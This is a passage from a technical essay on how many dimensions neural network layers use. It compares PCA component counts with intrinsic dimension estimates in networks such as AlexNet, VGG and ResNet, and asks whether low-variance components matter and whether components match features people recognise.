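For AlexNet's three fully connected layers, with 1,000 classes and 42 directions, this comes to about 116. Once the network classifies its training images correctly, larger scores lower the training loss, so training can favour the smaller number of directions.

The theory describes linear layers whose inputs can take any value, but Garrod and colleagues also tested real networks. They put fully connected layers at the end of a ResNet-20 and measured the effective rank of the network's average scores for each class. With the fewest layers, the effective rank was about nine on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, as neural collapse predicts. Adding layers lowered it, though less on CIFAR-10. Widening the layers generally raised it. AlexNet's fully connected layers are very wide, so their width would raise the effective rank while their depth would lower it.

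### Separating layer type from depth

Networks made only of fully connected layers make it possible to study the effect of a layer's position separately from its type. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained such networks on CIFAR-10, with 1,024 units per layer. For each layer, they counted the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix that were larger than a thousandth of the largest one. In a 12-layer network, a linear classifier attached to about the fifth layer was already nearly as accurate as the whole network. In later layers, the count fell to about ten, the number of classes. These layers all have the same type and width, so neither can explain the fall.

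VGG-19 showed a similar fall within its convolutional layers. The compressed part of the network began at layer 7, with nine more convolutional layers after it. In ResNet-34, the compressed part began around layer 20, and the number of components needed stayed higher than in the other networks, possibly because of the shortcut connections.

Counting the eigenvalues above a fixed fraction of the first can exaggerate a fall in dimensionality. If a spectrum follows a power law with an exponent of 1.35, 166 eigenvalues exceed a thousandth of the first. If the first ten then grow tenfold, as they might when class differences strengthen, only 30 exceed that fraction, although the remaining eigenvalues haven't changed. Some of the measured compression may therefore come from growth in the leading components.

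Richter, Malihi and colleagues connect the low share of dimensions used in late convolutional layers to the receptive field. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, saturation drops from the eighth convolutional layer onwards. That is the first layer whose inputs each depend on an area wider than the image (44 pixels, when the image is 32 pixels wide). Cutting the number of filters to an eighth didn't move the useful processing to later layers. On a 224-pixel image, even VGG-16's last convolutional layer covers only 196 pixels, and AlexNet's conv5 covers 163. The first layer to cover the whole image is therefore a fully connected one in both networks, so image coverage is another difference that coincides with layer type.

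Depth has a similar effect in networks that don't classify images. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found that effective rank fell from the lower layers to the higher ones in fully connected networks of 2, 8 and 16 layers trained to choose actions that earn rewards. But the layer with the most concentrated variance is not always the last. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in the language model Pythia-160M, a single component held 87–93% of the variance in layers 3 to 8, and 64% in the last layer, layer 11. In untrained copies of the model, a single component held about 4–5%.

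Feng and colleagues provide a comparison of layer types at the same position in the network. They counted how many leading principal components of a network's final features are needed to preserve 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet. Two of their networks are MLP-Mixers, which use fully connected layers in place of ordinary convolutions.

| Network | Main layer type | Components | Width | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
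| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 149 | 512 | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 131 | 2,048 | 6% |
| GluMixer-24 | Fully connected | 199 | 384 | 52% |
| ResMLP-S24 | Fully connected | 196 | 384 | 51% |

Here the convolutional networks use smaller shares of their dimensions, the reverse of the pattern in AlexNet. The numbers of components are much closer together than the shares, so width probably accounts for most of the difference in shares.

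Recent work also finds that training compresses both fully connected and convolutional networks. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that effective rank falls sharply during training in fully connected networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10, although its measure also depends on the size of the weights. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) proves that training can lead a two-layer convolutional network to a low-rank solution.

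These results favour depth and width over layer type as explanations, but none of the studies swapped one layer type for the other in an otherwise identical trained network. A test could replace a convolutional layer of 128 channels on an 8 × 8 grid with a fully connected layer of 8,192 inputs and 8,192 units, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Researchers would make the swap once near the start of the network and once near the end, retrain several copies each time, and run PCA on the flattened outputs for the same images. The fully connected version should need fewer components at both depths if layer type matters, while both versions should need fewer near the end if depth matters.

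The two layers would still differ in their number of weights, with 67 million in the fully connected layer and about 147,000 in the convolution. A third version could use 3 × 3 filters but learn separate ones for each position, which would take 9.4 million weights. Comparing it with the convolution would isolate the effect of sharing filters across positions, and comparing it with the fully connected layer would isolate the effect of connecting every unit to the whole map.

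## Curved data: component counts compared with intrinsic dimension

A component count measures how many straight directions the activations spread over, while intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. Activations that lie along a curve can spread over many directions, but their intrinsic dimension is one because a single number fixes each point's place on the curve. Similarly, a sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even when it is rolled up and takes up three dimensions of space.

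### One moving patch, many components

A bright patch of fixed width moves around a ring of 100 pixels on a dark background. Each image is a list of 100 numbers, but the patch's position determines all of them, so the intrinsic dimension is one. The number of principal components needed varies greatly with the patch's width.

| Width of the patch | Components for 80% of the variance | Components for 90% | Intrinsic dimension |
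|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 pixels | 19 | 25 | 1 |
| 1 pixel | 66 | 81 | 1 |

The covariance between two pixels depends only on how far apart they are, so the PCs are waves round the ring, generally two for each frequency. A narrow patch is a mixture of many frequencies, so its variance spreads over many waves. Two images of a one-pixel patch share no bright pixels unless the patch is in almost the same position in both, so PCA treats nearly every position as a separate feature.

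The same example can produce a long tail of eigenvalues. If the patch covers half the ring, the eigenvalues come in pairs that shrink roughly as 1, 1/9, 1/25 and so on, close to a power law with an exponent of 2. So a power-law spectrum doesn't prove that many things vary independently. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) point out more generally, in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, that the linear dimension can be as large as the dimension of the whole space if the factors behind the data are entangled enough.

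### The two-nearest-neighbour method

Nobody knows the true coordinates of a real layer, so researchers estimate how many there are from the distances between points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) uses only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

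In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius. If the data are spread evenly around a point, its nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that this neighbour lies within r₂/x of the centre is then (1/x)^d, so

P(μ > x) = x^(−d).

The density of the data has dropped out, which is the method's main attraction. For N points, the value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely is

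d = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

Facco and colleagues sort the ratios and fit a straight line whose slope, d, is the estimated dimension. They leave out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few outliers can ruin the fit. On a 20-dimensional test set full of outliers, the estimate was about 6 with those ratios and 22 without them. For 2,500 points on a rolled-up sheet, the estimate was 2.01.

High intrinsic dimensions are harder to estimate because the median ratio of distances, 2^(1/d), gets closer to 1 as d grows. It is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two, 1.035 in twenty and 1.007 in a hundred. Telling 100 dimensions from 120 therefore requires detecting a difference of about a tenth of a per cent in this ratio.

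### Intrinsic dimension in 14 ImageNet classifiers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied this method to AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets, all trained on ImageNet. They took 500 images from each of seven categories (koalas, butterflies and five kinds of dog), flattened the convolutional maps, estimated the dimension for each category separately, and then averaged the estimates.

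In the VGG networks and ResNets, the estimate climbed to between 100 and 120 about 20–40% of the way through the network, then fell steadily. AlexNet's rise was smaller. The estimate for the output layer was often around ten. Ansuini and colleagues expected this, since ten coordinates with two values each can label 1,024 categories. But a single coordinate with 1,000 distinct values could label 1,000 categories, so ten isn't a minimum. They also treat every estimate above about 20 as a lower bound, including those at the peak.

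Intrinsic dimension estimates for the last hidden layer, based on about 2,000 images from all categories, ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, where this layer is fc2. *NISP* reported that 2,234 components were needed for 95% of the variance in AlexNet's fc2, about 90 times the estimate of 25, although it used different images.

Networks with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer also made fewer errors on test images. The correlation between dimension and error was 0.94 over all 14 networks and 0.99 among the ResNets. It vanished when Ansuini and colleagues trained one VGG-16 design on CIFAR-10 fifty times, probably because accuracy hardly varied between the runs. So the result concerns differences between architectures. The 14 networks also come from only three families, so they are not independent cases. Deeper ResNets, for example, are more accurate,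 and their depth could also lower the dimension without the lower dimension causing the accuracy.

An experiment with shuffled labels is better evidence that the fall in intrinsic dimension in later layers is related to learning. When a small network memorised MNIST digits with random labels, its intrinsic dimension rose in the second half of the network.

### Component counts in the same layers

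Ansuini and colleagues also counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance, after scaling each unit to the same variance. In VGG-16's last hidden layer, the count was about 200, while the intrinsic dimension was about 18. In general, the component count was one to two orders of magnitude higher than the intrinsic dimension.

Training also affected the two measures differently. In an untrained VGG-16, the intrinsic dimension stayed nearly flat from layer to layer, while the trained network showed the rise and fall. The component counts had much the same profile in both networks. Some of that similarity may come from the sample size. If the counts used 500 images at a time, as the estimates for single categories did, no layer could have more than 499 components, whether or not it was trained. Training does change the activation spectrum in other experiments, such as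 those in which Paquette and colleagues found steeper spectra in the last layers.

Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the activations lie on curved surfaces. They take the absence of a sharp drop in the spectrum as one sign of this, but normally distributed data with a power-law spectrum has no sharp drop either, and it isn't curved. In a much stronger test, they generated normally distributed data with the same covariance as VGG-16's last hidden layer and estimated its dimension with the two-nearest-neighbour method. The estimate was far higher than for the real activations, and it kept growing with the number of points, while the estimate for the real activations stayed stable. The low estimate for the real activations therefore reflects structure that the covariance matrix doesn't capture.

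That structure need not be curvature. Suppose the images of 50 categories lie along 50 straight lines that all cross at one point, at right angles to each other. The intrinsic dimension is one almost everywhere, yet capturing 90% of the variance takes 45 components. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) cites evidence that many image datasets consist of separate pieces, roughly one per category.

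### Why the early rise can't be literal

The theorem of Feng and colleagues implies that the true intrinsic dimension cannot increase with depth. Schulte and Rügamer prove this for any layer that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L, which covers convolutions, fully connected layers, rectifiers and pooling. Such a layer maps points within a distance ρ of an input to points within Lρ of its output, so the ball of radius Lρ around the output contains at least as large a share of the data as the ball of radius ρ around the input. Intrinsic dimension measures how fast that share falls as the radius shrinks to zero, and the constant factor L does not affect this rate in the limit.

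The estimates may rise because they come from a finite set of points, as *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) points out. The paper describes what happens when one coordinate is multiplied by a large factor. Suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and one side is stretched to 100,000. Neighbouring points are then about 100 apart along a strip only 1 wide, so the nearest-neighbour distances barely reflect the width and the estimate drops to about one. Detecting the second dimension would take well over 100,000 points. A layer that undid the stretch would raise the estimate, even though the data had two dimensions throughout.

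Ansuini and colleagues had run nearly the same test by adding a random brightness shift to each MNIST image, equal for all its pixels. The estimated intrinsic dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% correctly, but the intrinsic dimension now rose in the early layers, which it hadn't done with the original digits. In ordinary photographs, overall brightness and contrast probably correspond to the stretched coordinate.

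PCA can mislead just as easily here. Nearly all of the variance lies along the stretched side of the strip, so the component count falls to one.

Estimates also depend on the distance scale. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a flat plane and added faint noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was two when they used about 1,000 of the points, but it rose as they used more, because the nearest neighbours were then close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them. They regard the number of directions with substantial variation as the useful quantity, and look for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

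On this reading, the early rise can reflect a real increase in the number of directions that matter at the distances between sampled images, even though the strict dimension can't increase. Schulte and Rügamer are more sceptical. Using 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, they found that the estimates fall further below the true value as the dimension grows, so even comparisons between layers may be unsafe. I expect the problem to be worst at the peak of the profile and milder in the last hidden layers, where the estimates are close to the range where the method works well.

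Schulte and Rügamer also compared the estimates with the entropy of the PCA spectrum, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. The two rose and fell together in AlexNet, VGG-16, two ResNets, vision transformers and language models. The estimates may therefore largely track how evenly variance is spread over straight directions, which is what PCA measures. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that component counts miss the effect of training, although entropy uses the whole spectrum of the unscaled activations and the earlier count stopped at 90% of the scaled variance. The match also rests on comparing curves by eye.

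Another way to allow for curvature is to run PCA on a very small region. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Local Dimension of Deep Manifold*, added slight noise to a single photograph thousands of times, passed the copies through VGG-19, and counted the directions before a sudden drop in the spectrum. The count declined from the last convolutional block to the fully connected layers, but the output layer still had a dimension of 1,000, the maximum, whereas Ansuini and colleagues found a dimension of around ten. Random noise changes an image in directions in which real photographs seldom differ, and the method counts these directions even if they have very little variance.

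### From 512 dimensions to 19

An estimate of intrinsic dimension would be more convincing if someone could rewrite the activations in that many coordinates. Gong and colleagues tried this with the 512 final features of a ResNet-34, using images from 100 ImageNet categories. To estimate the dimension, they linked each image to its nearest neighbours, measured distances along the links, and compared the distribution of those distances with the distribution on a sphere of known dimension. The estimate was 16 with four neighbours per image, 19 with nine, and 23 with fifteen, and they settled on 19.

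They then trained a second network to reduce the 512 features to 19 in several stages while preserving the distances along the links. A classifier that assigns each image to the category of its nearest neighbours was 83.4% accurate with all 512 features and 77.0% accurate with the 19 new ones. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.0%. The 19 features evidently keep most of the information about categories but make the categories harder to separate with flat boundaries. The loss could come from the mapping, from too low an estimate of the intrinsic dimension, or from both.

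A direct comparison with PCA used a face-recognition network that also has 512 features. The score is the share of genuine matches accepted when one in a thousand false matches is also accepted.

| Dimensions kept | PCA | Nonlinear mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 512 (all) | 96.74% | 96.74% |
| 128 | 96.80% | 96.44% |
| 64 | 91.71% | 96.50% |
| 32 | 66.38% | 96.31% |
| 10 | 16.04% | 92.33% |

At the estimated intrinsic dimension of 10, PCA is nearly useless, while the nonlinear mapping loses about four points. PCA needs 64 components to do about as well as the mapping does with 10. The mapping's reduction to about a sixth as many dimensions is substantial, but much smaller than the gap of one to two orders of magnitude between component counts and intrinsic dimensions in the ImageNet networks. With 128 components, a quarter of the total, PCA has no loss.

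### Component counts and complexity

A high component count shows that any accurate linear description of a layer's activations needs many dimensions. This matters for shrinking the layer with a linear projection. It also matters to some extent for the network itself, because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations. But a high count doesn't show that many things vary independently. The one-pixel patch needs 81 components for 90% of its variance, though only its position varies.

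A low count is more informative, because if k components hold all of the variance, the intrinsic dimension can't exceed k. The count of 42 components in fc1 uses a threshold of 80%, so it limits only the dimension of the part of the activations that those components capture. The remaining fifth of the variance could add more dimensions.

Intrinsic dimension has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the shape of the surface. A curve has one dimension however much it winds, but describing its turns may take as many numbers as a long list of PCs. The two-nearest-neighbour method also estimates the dimension without giving coordinates. Gong and colleagues had to train a deep network to get coordinates, and that network would itself need explaining. PCs are fixed directions that a person can inspect one at a time. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component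 Analysis* (2023) argues that a linear subspace is enough for some classifiers.

For a particular layer, probably the most useful check is to compare the estimated intrinsic dimension of its activations with that of normally distributed data with the same covariance. If the two are about equal, the component count is high because the activations vary more or less independently in many directions. If the dimension of the real activations is much lower, as in VGG-16, much of the count comes from curvature or separate clusters, and a list of PCs will make the layer look more complicated than it is.

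## What low-variance components contribute

A list of principal components (PCs) normally stops where the remaining ones each hold very little variance, which is safe only if those components also matter little. In most of AlexNet's layers, Dey and colleagues found that removing the top PCs hurt accuracy more than removing the top neurons, but that is weak evidence about the low-variance PCs. A more direct test is to give a classifier only the first few PCs of a layer, then add more and see where its accuracy stops rising.

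### Three classifiers on the first d components

Amit Harlev and colleagues ran this test in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, using a ResNet-18 that classifies 92.5% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. The network has eight residual blocks, each a pair of convolutional layers with a shortcut around them. The researchers took the activations after the first pooling layer and after each block, projected them onto the first d PCs, and trained three classifiers on the projections. They raised d from 1 to 20 in single steps, then in larger steps up to the full size of the layer.

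The nearest-neighbour classifier finds the ten training images with the closest activations and takes a vote among their labels. The class-centre classifier averages the training activations of each class and picks the class with the closest average. The support vector machine (SVM) separates the classes with flat boundaries, placing each as far as possible from the training images while allowing some on the wrong side.

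| Layers | Nearest neighbours | Class centres | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to block 4 | Best at about 100 PCs, then clearly worse | Best from about 100 PCs onwards | Improves up to the full layer |
| Blocks 5 to 8 | Matches the network within 10 PCs | Matches the network within 10 PCs | Matches the network within 10 PCs |

All three classifiers became more accurate with depth, and when all the PCs were used, the SVM was the most accurate throughout the network. About 100 PCs are enough for nearest neighbours or class centres to reach their best accuracy at any layer, but the remaining PCs keep improving the SVM in the first half of the network. The SVM's accuracy rose on test images, so it wasn't just memorising the training set, and the low-variance PCs of the early layers contain real information about the classes.

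Harlev and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of PCs that gives 90% of a classifier's best accuracy at each layer. In blocks 6 to 8, two or three PCs are enough for all three classifiers. From block 5 onwards, the PCs needed hold only 20–40% of the variance. The 90% criterion is generous, because if the best accuracy is 92.5%, the target is 83.25%, which lets the error rate rise from 7.5% to 16.75%. Still, ten PCs restore the network's full accuracy in these blocks.

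The other 60–80% of the variance may carry information about the classes rather than noise. Under full neural collapse, ten classes produce nine components of equal variance, so two of them hold 22% and three hold 33%, much as in blocks 6 to 8. The other six or seven would separate the classes just as strongly as the first two or three. They would be dispensable only because the ten clusters are tight enough to stay apart when projected onto two or three dimensions.

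Harlev and colleagues attribute the change at block 5 to neural collapse, and think the activations there are approximately equal to their class averages. Accuracy alone can't establish this, because variation within classes could be large without mixing the classes up. Sanyal and colleagues found that the activations of a ResNet-18, also on CIFAR-10, were not low-rank just before its last group of blocks. A 99% component count for block 6 would help settle this, since it would be nine under full collapse.

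The number of PCs needed also depends on the classifier. For class centres, and less clearly for nearest neighbours, it rises and then falls with depth, as intrinsic dimension does in the networks of Ansuini and colleagues. For the SVM, it starts very high and only falls. Harlev and colleagues infer from the rise and fall that the curved surface on which the activations lie probably fits into a flat subspace of about 100 dimensions. Classifier accuracy is poor evidence for this, because it would be just as high if the activations also varied in thousands of directions unrelated to the classes. The drop in nearest-neighbour accuracy beyond 100 PCs suggests that the later PCs do affect the distances between images.

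### Why the SVM gains from the tail

A component can be useless to two of these classifiers but decisive for the third. For example, suppose two classes have 5,000 training images each, and the layer has 100 PCs with variance 1 that are unrelated to the classes. Along one further PC, the class averages are +0.1 and −0.1, and each class has a standard deviation of 0.02. This last PC holds about 0.01% of the total variance.

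| Classifier | Accuracy with the first 100 PCs | Accuracy with all 101 PCs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbours | 50% | about 50% |
| Class centres | 50% | 54% |
| Best flat boundary | 50% | over 99.99% |

The squared distance between two images is about 200, with a standard deviation of 28, and a difference in class adds only 0.04. An image's nearest neighbours are therefore close to a random sample of both classes. In the class-centre classifier, each average is off by about 0.014 in each of the 100 unrelated directions, so the two averages differ by about 0.2 by chance. That is as large as the real difference, and the images vary 50 times as widely in the unrelated directions as along the last PC. A flat boundary avoids both problems because it can put all its weight on the last PC, where the classes are ten standard deviations apart.

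Real layers are less extreme, but the same mechanism could produce the results for blocks 1 to 4. The SVM is the most relevant of the three classifiers because the next layer of a network also takes weighted sums and can amplify a low-variance PC in the same way.

However, the SVM shows only that the information is there, and the network may not use it. When Garg and colleagues passed projected activations through the rest of a trained VGG-11, they could discard about 800 of 1,024 input directions at one layer without losing accuracy. Harlev and colleagues didn't run this test on the ResNet, so their results don't show how many of the low-variance components it needs.

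They also rescaled every unit to zero mean and unit standard deviation before running PCA. A unit uncorrelated with all the others then forms a PC with a variance of 1, the average for the layer, however weak its original signal was. PCs with variance well below 1 are mostly differences between units that otherwise rise and fall together. The SVM's gains may therefore come partly from small differences between similar units, and not from units with weak signals.

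Rescaling may also have contributed to the fall in nearest-neighbour accuracy. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for one image in a thousand and 0 for the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.032, so rescaling widens the gap between its two outputs from 1 to about 32. This adds about 1,000 to the squared distance between an image where the unit fires and nearly every other image, as much as 500 ordinary units add on average. One such unit could therefore put two similar photographs far apart. The drop might be smaller with raw activations. The 20–40% of variance also can't be compared directly with the 80% in AlexNet's fc1, because Dey and colleagues measured the latter without this rescaling.

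### The order in which components form

Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner traced the final PCs of ResNet-50 networks back through training on ImageNet and found that the high-variance components formed first, as one might also expect if variance tracks importance. They reported this in their 2026 conference poster, *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*.

The high-variance PCs were almost fully developed after one epoch. PCs with less variance converged gradually, and some didn't settle until the final epochs. Individual neurons didn't divide into early and late developers. The PCs developed in the same order when Chen and Bonner added a spatial constraint that makes units with similar functions cluster. They conclude that the most important features emerge first, and that PCs are the natural basis for studying what a network learns.

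But a component can form early without being important, because gradient descent tends to learn high-variance directions first whether or not they are useful. In the simplest case, a linear model trained on squared error, each step multiplies the error along each PC of the inputs by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the variance along that PC. If each step halves the error along the first PC, a PC with 1% of its variance needs 138 steps to halve its error. The model would therefore learn a low-variance direction late even if it were very useful. The comparison with a ResNet-50 is loose, since the variance of its activations itself results from training.

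The early completion of the top PCs could even be evidence that the tail matters. After one epoch, a ResNet-50 is normally far from its final accuracy on ImageNet. If its top PCs are already almost complete, much of the later improvement must come from lower PCs, small corrections to the top ones, or changes in other layers. The late PCs plausibly help with fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds. Measuring the accuracy at each epoch with only the first d PCs would test this.

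Some of the late convergence may come from mixing between neighbouring PCs in the tail rather than from learning. A small change in the weights can cause this mixing, much as a new sample of images can. If two PCs are rotated 45 degrees from their final directions within their shared plane, they already span the right plane, but the values along each have a correlation of only 0.71 with the final ones. Following a whole group of PCs, such as the 101st to the 200th, would avoid this problem.

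The lack of order among neurons is expected if each neuron mixes many PCs. A neuron's activation is a weighted sum of all the PCs, so if the weights are spread fairly evenly, every neuron is partly finished after one epoch but not fully finished until the end. This fits a distributed code, but it isn't separate evidence that variance measures importance.

### Effective dimensionality and the visual cortex

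In earlier work, *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) compared many networks to test whether layers with more dimensions better predict brain responses. Neuroscientists commonly use image classifiers as models of the brain. They show the same images to a network and an animal, fit a linear regression from a layer's activations to the recorded brain responses, and check how well it predicts the responses to new images.

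Their measure, effective dimensionality, is the participation ratio. They calculated it from 10,000 ImageNet images, after averaging each channel over all positions. They measured 568 convolutional layers from 46 networks, mostly ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, with a few AlexNets, VGG-16s and SqueezeNets. Some networks were trained on labelled images, some were trained on unlabelled images, and others had random weights.

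The main brain data came from 168 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. The animals had seen 3,200 images of objects on natural backgrounds. Elmoznino and Bonner fitted the regression on nine tenths of the images, tested it on the rest, and rotated the tenths. The score for a layer was

(r / r_max)²,

where r is the median correlation between predicted and actual responses, and r_max measures how reliable the recordings themselves are. A correlation of 0.5 with a reliability of 0.8 gives a score of 0.39.

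The score rose strongly with effective dimensionality. This relationship also held among networks at the same layer, where depth and the number of units are equal, and within each type of training, as well as among untrained networks. Human brain scans showed a similar result for a region that supports object recognition. The effect was weaker in most other visual regions and absent in the macaques' primary visual cortex, for which the images were simple synthetic textures. Many of the layers with the best predictions had spectra close to a power law with an exponent of 1.

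Elmoznino and Bonner then tested the networks on 50 categories that none of them had trained on. They averaged the activations of 50 images per category and assigned new images to the closest average. Layers with higher effective dimensionality did substantially better. We would expect this geometrically, because when the variation within a category spreads over more directions, less of it falls along the one direction that separates two categories. For example, suppose the images of each category fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, and the centres of two balls are 0.5 apart. About 20% of the images are closer to the wrong centre in 10 dimensions, compared with only about 0.6% in 100 dimensions.

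These results support slowly decaying spectra, but they don't show that the far tail is useful, because the participation ratio barely depends on it. If a layer has 20 components with variance 1, adding 1,000 with variance 0.001 raises the ratio only from 20 to 22. The evidence is therefore mostly about components in the middle of the spectrum, which are large enough to affect the ratio. Elmoznino and Bonner also reduced each layer to 1,000 components for the regressions to save computing time, which excluded any later ones. They got similar results when they instead shrank the layers by averaging neighbouring positions.

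The clearest objection comes from a preprint by Colin Conwell and colleagues, who found no correlation between effective dimensionality and how well a varied set of trained networks predicted brain responses. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that the set mixed convolutional networks with transformers and multilayer perceptrons, and that a network's design affects the spectrum regardless of what it learns. They add that the preprint's measure combined differences between channels with differences between positions. In their own data, including positions weakened the relationship without removing it. Their reply is reasonable, but it limits their result to networks of similar design, a limit they accept because normalisation can rescale the variance of any direction.

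Another limitation is that a regression with more independent inputs has more chances to include something the brain also represents. Testing on new images rules out overfitting but not this advantage. Elmoznino and Bonner's theory predicts that high-dimensional networks would do better even if the brain's representation were low-dimensional, so the result isn't evidence about the dimension of the cortex's representation. The 568 layers also come from only 46 networks, so they aren't independent.

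Ansuini and colleagues found that networks with a lower intrinsic dimension in their last hidden layer make fewer errors, which seems to conflict with the benefit of high dimensionality. Part of the explanation is that a curved surface can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high participation ratio. Elmoznino and Bonner also suggest that a network that only has to separate a fixed set of categories can discard differences within each category, such as an object's pose, but that those differences may help with new categories or with predicting brain activity. On this view, whether the low-variance components matter depends on the task.

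### A dominant component with little content

A component can also hold nearly all the variance but little of the content, so a component count of one doesn't mean that a layer represents little. In the language model Pythia-160M, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that one PC holds 92.7% of the variance at layer 3, because a few units take enormous values at a few positions in the text, but only 6% after the model's final normalisation. At layer 6, where the first PC holds about as much variance as at layer 3, classifiers trained to identify a text's topic, sentiment or emotion averaged 79.2% accuracy both with and without it. With the first PC alone they averaged 38.6%, not far above guessing. The model does need this PC for something, since fixing it at its average value raised the prediction loss from 3.98 to 4.20, compared with 3.99 for a random direction. But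 most of what distinguishes one text from another lies outside the first PC and is spread over many directions. The first 65 PCs explain about 97% of the variance at layer 6 but miss 44% of the variance outside the first PC. The same problem occurs in DINOv2, a vision transformer, where one PC holds 96% of the variance across image patches. Its share falls to about 4% in a version with extra tokens, called registers, that take over the large values.

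### Explanations that leave out the tail

How much an explanation loses by leaving out the tail depends partly on the next layer's weights. If that layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the total variance of its sums is

Σ λⱼ ‖Wvⱼ‖²,

where vⱼ is the j-th PC and λⱼ its variance. A PC with a hundredth of another's variance contributes just as much if W stretches it ten times as far. The table applies this to the 512-unit layer with a power-law exponent of 1, in which the first 20 PCs hold 53% of the variance.

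| How far W stretches the tail, compared with the first 20 PCs | Share of the next layer's variance that comes from the tail |
|---|---|
| Half as far | 18% |
| Equally far | 47% |
| Twice as far | 78% |

This share is easy to calculate from the weights and the covariance matrix, and it is more informative than the share of variance in the layer. But it is only one step closer to the output, and later layers may not use some of those sums. For a convolutional layer, the PCs would have to be computed from whole patches of the map, since each filter combines several positions.

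Checking the omitted components one by one can badly underestimate their joint effect. Suppose 400 tail components each separate two classes by a tenth of a standard deviation and vary independently within each class. A classifier that uses one of them is wrong 48% of the time, which is close to guessing, but one that uses all 400 is wrong only 16% of the time. Removing any one of them would hardly change the network's accuracy. The SVM's steady improvement in the early blocks of the ResNet-18 is consistent with class information being spread out in this way.

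Whether an explanation can leave out the low-variance components therefore depends on its purpose. Ten PCs may be enough to explain how the later blocks of that ResNet-18 separate CIFAR-10's ten classes. In the first four blocks, ten PCs would omit information that later layers might use. If someone reuses the network's features to recognise new categories, PCs chosen for the original classes could omit the differences that distinguish the new ones.

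The most direct way to check whether low-variance components matter is to fix them at their average values, run the rest of the network, and compare its predictions with the originals image by image, not just in overall accuracy. The images have to be the kind that the explanation covers, because a component that hardly varies across ordinary photographs may vary a great deal across X-rays.

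## Whether components match features people recognise

A PC can affect a network's predictions and still mean nothing to a person. The 22 participants in the AlexNet study only had to see that images changed smoothly along a PC, not name what was changing. PCs are easiest to compare with recognisable features, such as the angle of an edge, in a layer whose features the researchers chose themselves.

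### A layer with three known features

For their 2020 workshop paper, Dey and colleagues built a layer of 28 Gabor filters, which detect edges and stripes. Each filter is a wave that fades out from the centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/8) · cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ) + ψ).

The frequency f sets how close together the stripes are, the angle θ sets which way they run, and the phase ψ sets where the light and dark bands fall. Dey and colleagues report in their appendix that they drew these values at random from 0.2 to 0.3 cycles per pixel for frequency, 0° to 90° for angle and −90° to 90° for phase. The filters differ only in these three features, so a method that works should find them in the layer's activations.

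They tried four methods. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the activations vary independently, whereas PCA only requires the values along different components to be uncorrelated. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, with no negative numbers in the directions or weights. Locally linear embedding is designed to flatten a curved surface while preserving how each point relates to its neighbours.

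| Feature | PCA | ICA | NMF | Locally linear embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | found | found | missed | missed |
| Angle | missed | found | missed | missed |
| Phase | found | found | missed | missed |

The results were the same with three components and with six.

PCA probably kept the information about the angle, but its axes didn't match it. Dey and colleagues used the software library scikit-learn, whose standard version of ICA first runs PCA and keeps only as many PCs as the user requests components. With three components, both methods would therefore have worked in the same three-dimensional space, where ICA found the angle by using different axes. An analyst could also apply ICA to the 42 PCs that hold 80% of the variance in AlexNet's fc1. This would replace them with 42 other directions that together hold the same variance but might be easier to recognise.

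NMF may have failed because the images were made to match only the direction of the target activations, not their length. For PCA and ICA, a point along a component is the mean plus some multiple of the component, so its direction changes from one end of the row to the other. NMF adds no mean, so if the other components are set to zero, every point in the row is a multiple of the same vector and all the images should look alike. This fits the reported result that images did not vary meaningfully along any NMF component.

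### Seven expected features in InceptionV1

Dey and colleagues then compared PCA and ICA on the first two layers of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014. Nobody knows for certain which features a trained layer has, so they used a list of features from an earlier study by Chris Olah and others, who had sorted the neurons of these layers by hand. The list has three edge features (frequency, angle and phase) and four colour contrasts (green/purple, orange/blue, green/red and blue/red).

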